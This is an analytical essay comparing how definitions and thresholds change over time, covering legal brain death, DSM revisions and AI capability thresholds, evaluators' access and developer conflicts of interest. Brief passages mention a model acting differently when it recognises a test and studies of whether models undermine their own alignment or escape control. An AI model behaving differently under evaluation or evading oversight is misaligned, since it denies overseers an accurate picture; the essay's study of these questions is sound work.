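California's threshold of 10^26 operations will stay in the statute until the legislature changes it, but the capability developers can get from that many operations will change sooner. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and the law would not cover the new model.

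The wording of a definition, the tests people use to apply it and the verdicts they reach can each change without the others. In California's case, the wording and the test (adding up operations) would stay the same, but the verdict on a given level of ability would change. With brain death, the wording has stayed the same but the tests have changed.

### One Act, three sets of guidelines

The wording of the UDDA has not changed since 1981. The American Academy of Neurology published guidelines for the tests for brain death in 1995 and revised them in 2010 and 2023. The 2010 revision mostly clarified the instructions. *Variability in Diagnosing Brain Death at an Academic Medical Center* reports that a 2008 study had found many hospitals followed the first version only loosely. *What happens in the brain when we die?* notes that the Academy saw nothing that invalidated the 1995 criteria.

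In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies replaced the separate brain death guidelines for adults and children with a single document. The experts relied on a consensus process because high-quality evidence was lacking, according to the Academy's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023). They also added advice for newer treatments, such as machines that oxygenate the blood outside the body, according to the abstract of the *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Guideline* (2023).

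More important legally, the societies also replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and reaffirmed that doctors may declare death even if the brain still releases hormones. The Academy had taken the same position on hormones in 2019, when it acknowledged that such patients did not meet the legal definition. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, which is critical of the guideline, points out that the 2023 version omits this acknowledgement. The Academy conceded in 2023 that doctors had wrongly diagnosed brain death in two patients. Until then, it had maintained that nobody diagnosed under its criteria had recovered any brain function.

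Doctors did not apply the old guidelines uniformly, so it is hard to tell how much the new ones changed the verdicts. Whether a patient counts as dead may depend more on the doctor than on the edition of the guidelines. The same article describes a survey of physicians at academic hospitals in which only 25 per cent reported examining patients as the Academy recommended. About 10 per cent did not complete the apnea test, and 28 per cent said they ordered a further test to confirm death when a patient breathed during the apnea test, although a breath means that the patient is alive.

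A few states have amended their statutes. Nevada's legislature did so after a dispute in the state's supreme court over what counted as "accepted medical standards". The amended statute names the Academy's guidelines and includes any later revisions, so the Academy can now change Nevada's legal test by publishing a revision.

### The attempt to rewrite the Act

The Uniform Law Commission, which had helped to draft the UDDA, began to consider a revision in 2020. A study committee spent about a year on the complaints and recommended a new text. A drafting committee then started work in 2021, with more than 100 outside observers. It faced five main questions:

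1. Should "irreversible" become "permanent"?
2. Does "all functions of the entire brain" include the hormone release that the standard tests do not check?
3. Whose standards are the "accepted medical standards"?
4. Do doctors need consent before they test for brain death?
5. What should a hospital do when someone objects to the use of brain criteria?

The committee soon decided against dropping brain death from the Act. Bernat, one of the observers, reports that the study and drafting committees also agreed that when accepted medical practice and a statute diverge, lawmakers should usually change the statute. That principle favoured the neurologists, because the practice at issue was theirs.

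In June 2023 the committee circulated a discussion draft, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), with two versions of the definition. Option 1 kept the 1981 wording with small stylistic changes. Option 2 required either permanent loss of circulation and breathing, or permanent coma together with loss of spontaneous breathing and of the brainstem reflexes. The second half of Option 2 is nearly a list of what doctors check at the bedside, so it would have made the test itself the criterion. Doctors could have kept declaring the same patients dead, and the mismatch over the hypothalamus would have disappeared because the law would no longer have required its functions to stop.

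The draft also contained three sections that were optional for each state. One gave families reasonable time to gather before a hospital withdrew support. Another required hospitals to try to notify the family or other surrogate before testing, but did not require consent. The last let people object in advance to being declared dead by brain criteria, and required hospitals to comply. The draft did not answer the third of the five questions. It kept the phrase "accepted medical standards" without saying who sets them.

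### Who opposed what

The neurologist Ariane Lewis, another of the observers, reviewed comments that 41 organisations sent to the Commission between January and July 2023. Thirty-four of the organisations (83 per cent) wanted a revision, according to NYU Langone (2023), the hospital system where she works, but they disagreed about what to change. Most medical organisations wanted the law to match their tests. Patient advocacy groups wanted hospitals to obtain the family's consent before removing a ventilator, which the medical organisations opposed. Some religious and advocacy groups wanted to abandon brain criteria.

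The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected to Option 2 in particular. In a joint submission, they accepted the loss of all brain function as a standard for death but called the new version "partial brain death". They asked the Commission to keep the existing wording and urge doctors to improve the tests, and warned that a weaker standard could deter people from becoming organ donors. Texas Right to Life (2023), an anti-abortion group, also opposed Option 2 but supported the three optional sections. According to Heartland Daily News, other opponents included National Right to Life and The Arc, a disability organisation.

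Doctors were divided too. Stein (2024), in *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death*, reported for NPR that the American College of Physicians thought three criteria were too few and unjustifiably prioritized some brain functions over others. Peter Langrock, a Vermont lawyer on the drafting committee, told Stein that the Act was working and that a revision could only make state laws less uniform.

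The neurologists and the bishops agreed that the legal definition of death did not match the tests doctors used to declare it. The neurologists wanted to change the wording of the law so that the same patients would still be declared dead, while the bishops wanted to keep the wording, which would have meant stricter tests and fewer patients declared dead.

### Why the Commission stopped

The Commission discussed the draft at its annual meeting in July 2023, and in late September the committee's leaders paused the work. In an e-mail quoted by Heartland Daily News, they wrote that they would reconsider if they saw a path to a "widely enactable revised act". They scheduled no more meetings. Less than a month later, the medical societies published their new guideline.

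Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, gave their reasons in an editorial, *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024). They wanted more time for public discussion and to see how changes in medical standards fared in practice and in court. They also observed that revising an existing statute involves different hurdles from writing one where there is little law. Stein reports a more political worry, that legislatures already divided over abortion would each pass something different.

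*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary from late 2025, gives a scientific explanation. During the deliberations, it became clear that a body could survive for years without a working brain, which contradicted the reasoning behind the 1981 Act, and the commissioners could not agree on what this implied. This probably explains some of the opposition, but Shewmon's cases of long survival had been public since 1998. The bishops and the American College of Physicians also still accepted the whole-brain standard and objected only to weakening it.

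Disagreement alone does not explain why the UDDA was not revised in 2023. *Defining Death Anew* reports that people also disagreed about the concept of death in 1981, and that the drafters won support by avoiding the philosophical questions. The drafters also had a stronger argument for compromise, because the alternative was the existing patchwork of state laws. In 2023, the alternative was keeping the UDDA, which each group found more acceptable than another group's revision. The act therefore stayed the same, although 83 per cent supported some change.

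### New uses for the old words

A transplant procedure has since raised further doubts about the other half of the Act, which concerns circulation and breathing. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons connect a donor to a pump a few minutes after the heart has stopped and doctors have declared death. The pump sends blood through the heart, lungs, liver and kidneys to keep them fit for transplant. Surgeons clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood out of the brain.

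NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that blood reached the brain in some cases, and that a transplant surgeon, Claire Morgan, described seeing "signs of life". On 6 November 2026, the board of the national transplant network approved the first national policy on the procedure, which takes effect on 6 December. Surgeons must also cut the vessels above the clamps, so that any blood that leaks past the clamps drains away. Critics say most surgeons already did this.

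The word "permanent" would not settle whether these donors are dead. It was meant to cover donors whose hearts doctors could restart but won't. Here the surgeons do restart the circulation, and the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that this means the donors are no longer dead. A defender could answer that only circulation to the brain matters. Bernat and his two colleagues took a similar view in 1981, when they held that loss of heartbeat and breathing was only a test for loss of brain function. Bernat wrote in 2023 that the point had probably been mostly theoretical in 1981, but that procedures like this one had given it practical consequences.

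In 2026, the Kentucky General Assembly also considered a requirement to pause organ removal if new signs of life appear. Although legislators were worried about mistaken declarations of death, the text barely changes the definition of death. It repeats the UDDA's two grounds almost word for word, though it omits "all" before "functions".

### Moving people between diagnoses

The American Psychiatric Association can rewrite the DSM without legislative approval. Since DSM-III, it has published revised versions in 1987, 1994, 2000, 2013 and 2022. Two changes in the 2013 edition, DSM-5, show how differently new wording can affect diagnoses.

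Under DSM-IV, clinicians did not normally diagnose major depression in someone who had recently lost a loved one unless the symptoms lasted more than two months or included signs of something worse, such as suicidal thoughts or a marked inability to function. DSM-5 removed this bereavement exclusion. Supporters of the change argued that depression after a death resembles depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, which DSM-IV did not exclude. Opponents thought psychiatrists would start treating ordinary grief as an illness.

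Wakefield and Schmitz compared people whose depression fitted the exclusion with others who had been depressed. About 4 per cent of the first group had another episode within a year, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. The first group was small, but the result suggests that the exclusion separated two kinds of people reasonably well. Supporters of removing the exclusion could accept this and still ask why it covered only bereavement, and Wakefield himself had argued for extending it to other losses. In 2022, nine years after removing the exclusion for short grief, the Association added prolonged grief disorder, a new diagnosis for severe grief that lasts at least a year in adults.

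The other change merged Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and a residual category into a single autism spectrum disorder. Before DSM-5 came out, researchers applied its draft criteria to people who already had one of the old diagnoses, and their results differed widely. In 2012 James McPartland and two colleagues found that about 61 per cent of these people met the draft criteria, but only 25 per cent of those with Asperger's did. The same year, Marisela Huerta and colleagues found that 91 per cent of children with one of the old diagnoses met them.

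Much of the difference may come from the records. McPartland's team used data from the early 1990s, which clinicians had collected with the DSM-IV checklist in mind, so the records lacked some of the behaviour in the new criteria. Huerta's team had detailed interviews with parents and direct observations. Their version of the new criteria produced a high figure, but it also wrongly included many children who had other conditions.

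The Association prevented most of the disruption with one sentence in the manual, which said that anyone with a well-established diagnosis under the old categories should receive the new one. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention applied both editions' definitions to the records of eight-year-olds in 2014, the totals were nearly the same, partly because an earlier diagnosis was enough to qualify under the new definition. A committee can change its wording a great deal and keep existing verdicts stable if the new rule accepts them, but this does not protect people whom clinicians assess for the first time.

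Diagnoses also change when clinicians come to prefer one category over another. Marissa King and Peter Bearman attributed about a quarter of the growth in California's autism cases between 1992 and 2005 to people who already had a diagnosis of intellectual disability and later received an autism diagnosis as well.

The Association now considers proposed changes continuously. In early 2026 a committee it appointed published its first plans for the next manual. It proposed replacing "Statistical" in the title with "Scientific", making room for biological measures as researchers validate them, and making updates easier. Frequent small changes would disrupt clinicians less than a new edition every 10 or 20 years, but they would make it harder for researchers to compare patients diagnosed a few years apart.

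### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and version 3.4 in July 2026. It lists seven versions in between, three of which came out about a month apart in the spring of 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI has published two, and in the second it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability.

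Some of these revisions were small, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, was a major one. The first version had defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

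Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic put its notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It wrote in its announcement that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years. Firstpost reports that it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred a more flexible response over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

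The argument about competitors has some force, because if one company stops and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from less careful developers. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion seems too strong, since a company can keep some promises and drop others. But outsiders can reasonably conclude that they should not rely on a promise that the company can withdraw by publishing a new version of its policy.

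This change mainly reduced what a company has to do once it is judged to have reached a threshold. A threshold can matter less for this reason even if its wording and tests stay the same.

### Tests that models outgrow

Anthropic's tests were becoming less useful at about the same time. Earlier versions of the policy included a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this threshold that Anthropic could no longer use them to show the model was below it. Anthropic relied partly on the judgment of its own staff, who thought the model could not replace such a researcher.

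Version 3.0 came out later that month. Its research threshold, which Anthropic said in November it had met, is much higher than the old one. The timing does not show that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, since a company could reasonably decide that the old one no longer marked where serious danger begins. But a change of wording just as test results stop being reassuring is hard for outsiders to interpret, and Anthropic made both decisions itself.

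A test of AI ability stops distinguishing new models once they all pass it. Neurologists have not had this problem. A better ventilator does not help a patient with a dead brainstem pass the apnea test, so a test from 1981 still distinguishes these patients from patients whose brainstem is not dead.

### How the laws can change

The European Union and California both expected their thresholds to go out of date. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, and add benchmarks and other indicators, without passing a new law. It uses a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

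California's legislature kept the power to change the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend any changes. The department must consider technical developments and the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should also prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Definitions based on training compute meet these criteria better than definitions based on tests of dangerous ability.

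The yearly review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. Large developers can still change those thresholds. The law requires them to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, which makes changes visible but does not make the thresholds more stable.

### When a category changes what it describes

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people respond to the categories experts put them in. They may change how they behave or see themselves, until the description no longer fits and the experts have to revise it. He called this a looping effect. For example, after Asperger's disorder entered the DSM in 1994, people with the diagnosis formed communities and some began to call themselves "Aspies". By the time the American Psychiatric Association proposed removing the category, it had become part of their identity,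 and some objected.

With AI models, the developer is usually the one who responds to a threshold, by changing the model, the test or the safeguards. A company might remove virology papers from its training data so that its next model stays below a biological weapons threshold. If that model really can't help anyone make a weapon, the threshold has served its purpose. But if the company replaces a hard test with an easier one, or trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay outside California's law, the model is classified differently but may be just as dangerous. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, which could change its classification without any decision by the developer.

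Looping effects among people usually take years, because a diagnosis has to spread through clinics, schools and families. An AI developer can respond to a new threshold in its next training run. The developer also has a clearer motive than most patients, since the threshold may determine whether it can sell the model.

### Which definitions last?

These cases suggest that a definition's wording will tend to persist when many parties rely on it, even as the tests for meeting it change, and will change sooner when one party can rewrite it. The UDDA and Anthropic's policy fit this prediction well, but the prediction was drawn from them, so the other cases are a better check.

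| Definition | Who must agree to new wording | Changes of wording |
|---|---|---|
| UDDA | The Uniform Law Commission, then each state legislature | None in the model Act since 1981 |
| Planet | A vote of IAU members | None since 2006 |
| DSM diagnoses | The American Psychiatric Association | Five revised versions since 1980 |
| AGI in the Microsoft contract | Two companies | Reportedly changed in 2023, apparently dropped in 2026 |
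| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | None found since at least 2019 |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Anthropic | Nine versions of the policy since 2023 |

The DSM counts against the first half of the prediction. Insurers, courts, schools and researchers rely on it, yet its wording changes every decade or so. Microsoft and OpenAI also relied heavily on their contract's definition of AGI, which lasted less than seven years. In both cases, few parties had to agree to a change. Reliance seems to protect wording mainly when the people who rely on it can block a revision, as the critics of Option 2 could in practice. When they can't, they may still get protection for existing verdicts, as people who already had an Asperger's diagnosis did.

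OpenAI's Charter is an exception to the second half. A body that controls a definition can change it quickly, but it also needs a reason to. OpenAI could have rewritten the Charter's definition of AGI at any time and apparently left it alone. It had little reason to change the wording, because little depended on it once the contract had its own definition. The IAU's definition of a planet has probably lasted for a similar reason.

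The wording of a definition will probably change when the result it gives harms the interests of the people who can change it. Company thresholds are likely to change whenever a new model comes close to one. Statutes will take longer to change, and in the meantime people will push to change the parts of the rules that are easier to revise, which in California are the companies' own thresholds and tests.

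AI thresholds need more frequent revision than brain death guidelines did, because AI is changing quickly. The Academy of Neurology left 15 years between its first two guidelines and 13 between the next two, and the patients' condition was much the same throughout. An AI threshold left unchanged for 13 years would become useless long before the next revision. Frequent revision is therefore not in itself a bad sign, and some of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy may have been improvements. But it leaves regulators little time to assess one version before the next appears. Anthropic published five versions in 2026, all before California's first yearly review was due.

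## Who has shaped such definitions, and what did they stand to gain?

Anthropic could publish five versions of its policy in 2026 because it needs nobody else's agreement to change it. It also sells the models that the policy can restrict, so it has a financial interest in where the thresholds are set. This doesn't prove that it has distorted any of them for its own benefit.

An interested party can influence a definition by choosing the people who write or apply it, by paying them, or by controlling the evidence they see. Outsiders can usually find out who sat on a committee, and sometimes who paid its members. It is much harder to find out what evidence never reached the committee or the public. To show that the influence mattered, outsiders also need some idea of what would have happened without it.

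### Organs and the Harvard report

Letters and drafts from Henry Beecher's committee survive at Harvard, and historians disagree about how far they show that doctors redefined death to get organs.

In October 1967 Beecher wrote to the dean, Robert Ebert, that he and the surgeon Joseph Murray thought it was time to reconsider the definition of death, and mentioned that hospitals had patients waiting for donors. Ebert put Murray, who had performed the first successful kidney transplant, on the committee, along with John Merrill, a kidney specialist who had worked on the same operation. An early draft of the report referred to a great need for the organs of hopelessly comatose patients. Ebert objected that this sounded as if the committee wanted to redefine death to obtain them. The published version has only a milder sentence about obsolete criteria causing controversy. Giacomini (1997) argued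 in *A change of heart and a change of mind?* that the interests of transplant medicine had helped to shape the redefinition, and that new technology alone had not forced it.

Belkin (2003), in *Brain death and the historical understanding of bioethics*, gave more weight to concerns Beecher had already written about, namely unethical experiments on patients and when doctors may stop treating someone who cannot recover. Wijdicks (2003), in *The neurologist and Harvard criteria for brain death*, emphasised the neurologists on the committee. One member, Robert Schwab, had been working since the early 1960s on criteria based on a flat EEG and absent reflexes and breathing. The committee's report also advised that the doctors who declare a patient dead should have no part in a later transplant.

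Both sides may be right, because they are partly answering different questions. The letters are good evidence that transplantation helped put the subject on the agenda, and Ebert's edit shows that the published reasons were worded more discreetly than the drafted ones. The tests themselves seem to have come mostly from neurology. A committee that cared only about the supply of organs would have had little reason to make doctors wait 24 hours and repeat every test, since organs can deteriorate in that time. Even without transplantation, doctors would probably have adopted some brain-based standard, though perhaps not in 1968, because ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working.

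### Drug company money and the DSM

*Financial ties between DSM-IV panel members and the pharmaceutical industry* (Cosgrove, Krimsky and colleagues, 2006) found that 95 of 170 people who had worked on DSM-IV and its text revision (56 per cent) had at least one financial tie to the industry. These ties included research funding, consulting fees and shares. Every member of the panels on mood disorders and on schizophrenia had at least one.

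For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association required panel members to disclose their interests. It also limited them to $10,000 a year from industry and $50,000 in shares, but exempted unrestricted research grants. *A comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 panel members' financial associations with industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) then found ties among 69 per cent of the DSM-5 task force, compared with 57 per cent for DSM-IV. The Association replied that 72 per cent of DSM-5 members had reported no industry relationship in the previous year. The two figures are compatible because the Association also counted the working groups and covered a shorter period. Neither figure shows whether the limit worked, because a member whose consulting fees fell from $100,000 to $9,000 would still count as having a tie.

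*Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis and colleagues, BMJ, 2024) used a federal database in which companies must report their payments to American physicians, rather than relying on what members disclosed. The database covered 92 of the 168 people who worked on the 2022 revision. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of the 92 (60 per cent) received payments totalling $14.2 million. The average was about $258,000 per recipient, but this is a poor guide to what a typical member received, since the most common payments were for food and drink.

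None of these studies shows that money changed a diagnosis. Drug companies hire leading experts, who also get onto panels, so financial ties would be common even if they had no effect. Ties were most common on panels for conditions that doctors mainly treat with drugs, as one would expect with or without bias. A better study would test whether panels with more ties widened their diagnoses more than other panels did.

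When DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion for major depression, more people became eligible for a diagnosis that often leads to antidepressants. Cosgrove and Krimsky found that two-thirds of the mood disorders panel had ties to drug companies. But the American Psychiatric Association also kept mixed anxiety-depressive disorder out of the main manual, although including it could have created another large market. In the field trials, clinicians agreed on that diagnosis no more often than chance (a kappa of zero), and the Association would have had trouble defending it in public. Published test results may therefore limit what a panel with financial interests can do.

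### Who picks the experts?

Zachar and Kendler think a scientific community should leave a disagreement open if it practically can. If it can't, they would give the decision to recognised experts who consult widely. But someone has to choose the experts, and a representative group may be unable to decide, while a narrow one may be biased.

When psychiatrists debated in 1973 whether homosexuality should remain a diagnosis, critics complained that the nomenclature committee had no specialists in the subject. But many of those specialists wanted to keep the diagnosis because they had built their careers on it. Opponents of removal asked for a specially appointed committee with a more balanced membership. Zachar and Kendler suspect that people who complained about deciding science by a vote mostly minded which group had won. Psychoanalysts had lost to younger researchers, much as planetary scientists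 who focus on geology later lost to those who study orbits in the vote on the definition of a planet.

However, choosing a committee's members doesn't guarantee the result. After the IAU's panel of specialists failed to agree, its executive appointed a smaller, more varied committee. That committee agreed unanimously on a draft, but the astronomers in Prague rejected it.

Zachar and Kendler argue that any science can have disputes like these when three conditions hold: an abstract category groups together very different things, the classification matters psychologically, socially or economically, and the existing classification doesn't account for all the data. AI thresholds seem to meet all three. "Dangerous capability" covers advice on viruses, attacks on computer networks and the automation of research, which have little in common except the harm they might lead to. A model's classification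 may determine whether a company can sell it. And the existing tests don't work well for new models, some of which get nearly full marks on tests Anthropic once used to show that a model was below a threshold.

The three conditions also don't capture a difference in who can see the evidence. Anyone could look up Pluto's orbit, and psychiatrists on both sides could read Evelyn Hooker's study, but much of the evidence about an AI model is on the developer's own computers.

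### When the developer holds the evidence

Aguilera Briones proposes auditing any definition of AGI by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that something meets it, whether outsiders can verify that, and who may revise it. The same questions work for capability thresholds, and for Anthropic's thresholds the answer to nearly all of them is Anthropic itself. Aguilera Briones adds that a criterion is less fit to be a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the criterion false. A safety framework doesn't need the agreement of anyone with an opposing interest, whereas in the Microsoft contract each company had a reason to resist a definition that suited the other.

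Until recently, developers also controlled what outside evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential information the public report could include. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covered another part of the August risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed an earlier review, readers might never have heard of it.

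In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but can't veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports.

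A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has an agreed scope, and the agreements include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail. The table compares Apollo's and Transluce's arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

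| Evaluator | Team and length | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | The company's risk assessments and internal data | Its own reports, without a veto but with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
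| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Its assessment, for the company and the public |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitments under the White House accord and praises its choice of evaluators. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to tell whether models can act against users.

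Apollo could tell the public about this because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. That right matters because an evaluator with too little access may find nothing wrong, which could falsely reassure readers who don't know about the limits.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR had already criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports before it moved into the company's offices. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It concluded that the report's evidence did not show the risk was very low, but it still agreed that it was, based on its own tests since the model's release and the absence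 of any public report of the model automating a key field of research.

The November assessment was much more thorough. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

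The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may have been understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

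METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this guess to calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. With estimates this uncertain, honest people could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central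 estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This is better evidence of bias than a list of payments, because the same company described the same evidence in two ways and gave the public the more reassuring description. It resembles Ebert's edit to the Harvard draft. It is still not proof, since Anthropic may have shortened the passage to protect confidential figures, and its central estimate was below two. But "less than two" also meant that the company had not met its own threshold, and the public version omitted the doubt about whether it had.

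Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Keeping the redacted material from other developers may serve safety, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

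### How independent are the evaluators?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the company's models for its research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Free use of a model is worth money, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same shared office. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the donors meant the money to reach METR. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators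 to bank examiners, but it can end METR's access, while a bank can't send its examiners away.

Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its most critical findings. Those findings count against the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic. So does the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which means they changed their minds because of what they saw. The objection about access still applies, because an evaluator who depends on permission may become more careful over time without being asked.

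Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better but isn't available yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

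METR and Accenture illustrate Zachar and Kendler's problem. The people who know most about testing advanced models often have worked with the companies that build them, share those companies' social circles or need their permission. People without those ties would take longer to notice a misleading test.

### The case for leaving it to developers

A developer can reply that it knows its models best, and that outsiders might write worse thresholds. Its researchers watch a model change during training and know which test results to distrust. A legislature that writes a rule too early could require everyone to use a test that stops working a year later. The Uniform Determination of Death Act's drafters had a similar worry, and left the tests for death to the medical profession.

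*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) supports part of this from outside the companies. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She adds that companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to verify, so it is too early to talk about auditing them. Irene Solaiman, a policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point when METR began working inside Anthropic, saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

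But Cotra concludes that companies and evaluators should publish much more of their evidence. Competing developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If an investigator publishes only a verdict, they might be careless or too friendly without anyone knowing. Her argument gives developers a good reason to help design the tests, but not to be the only people who see the results, unless publishing them would be dangerous.

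### How would capture show?

The earlier cases suggest that interested parties can influence when a question comes up and which reasons reach the public more easily than they can win a verdict that clearly contradicts published evidence. AI developers will therefore probably have the most influence over borderline verdicts based on private data. If they use it, those verdicts will tend to favor them, their public reports will be more reassuring than their private ones, and evaluators who publish unwelcome findings will find it harder to get access again.

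Honest mistakes should sometimes help the developer and sometimes hurt it. If both were equally likely, five independent mistakes would all help the developer only one time in 32. Even a short public list of verdicts that later evidence overturned would therefore help show whether the verdicts were biased, provided that whoever compiled it did not search for cases that favored one side.

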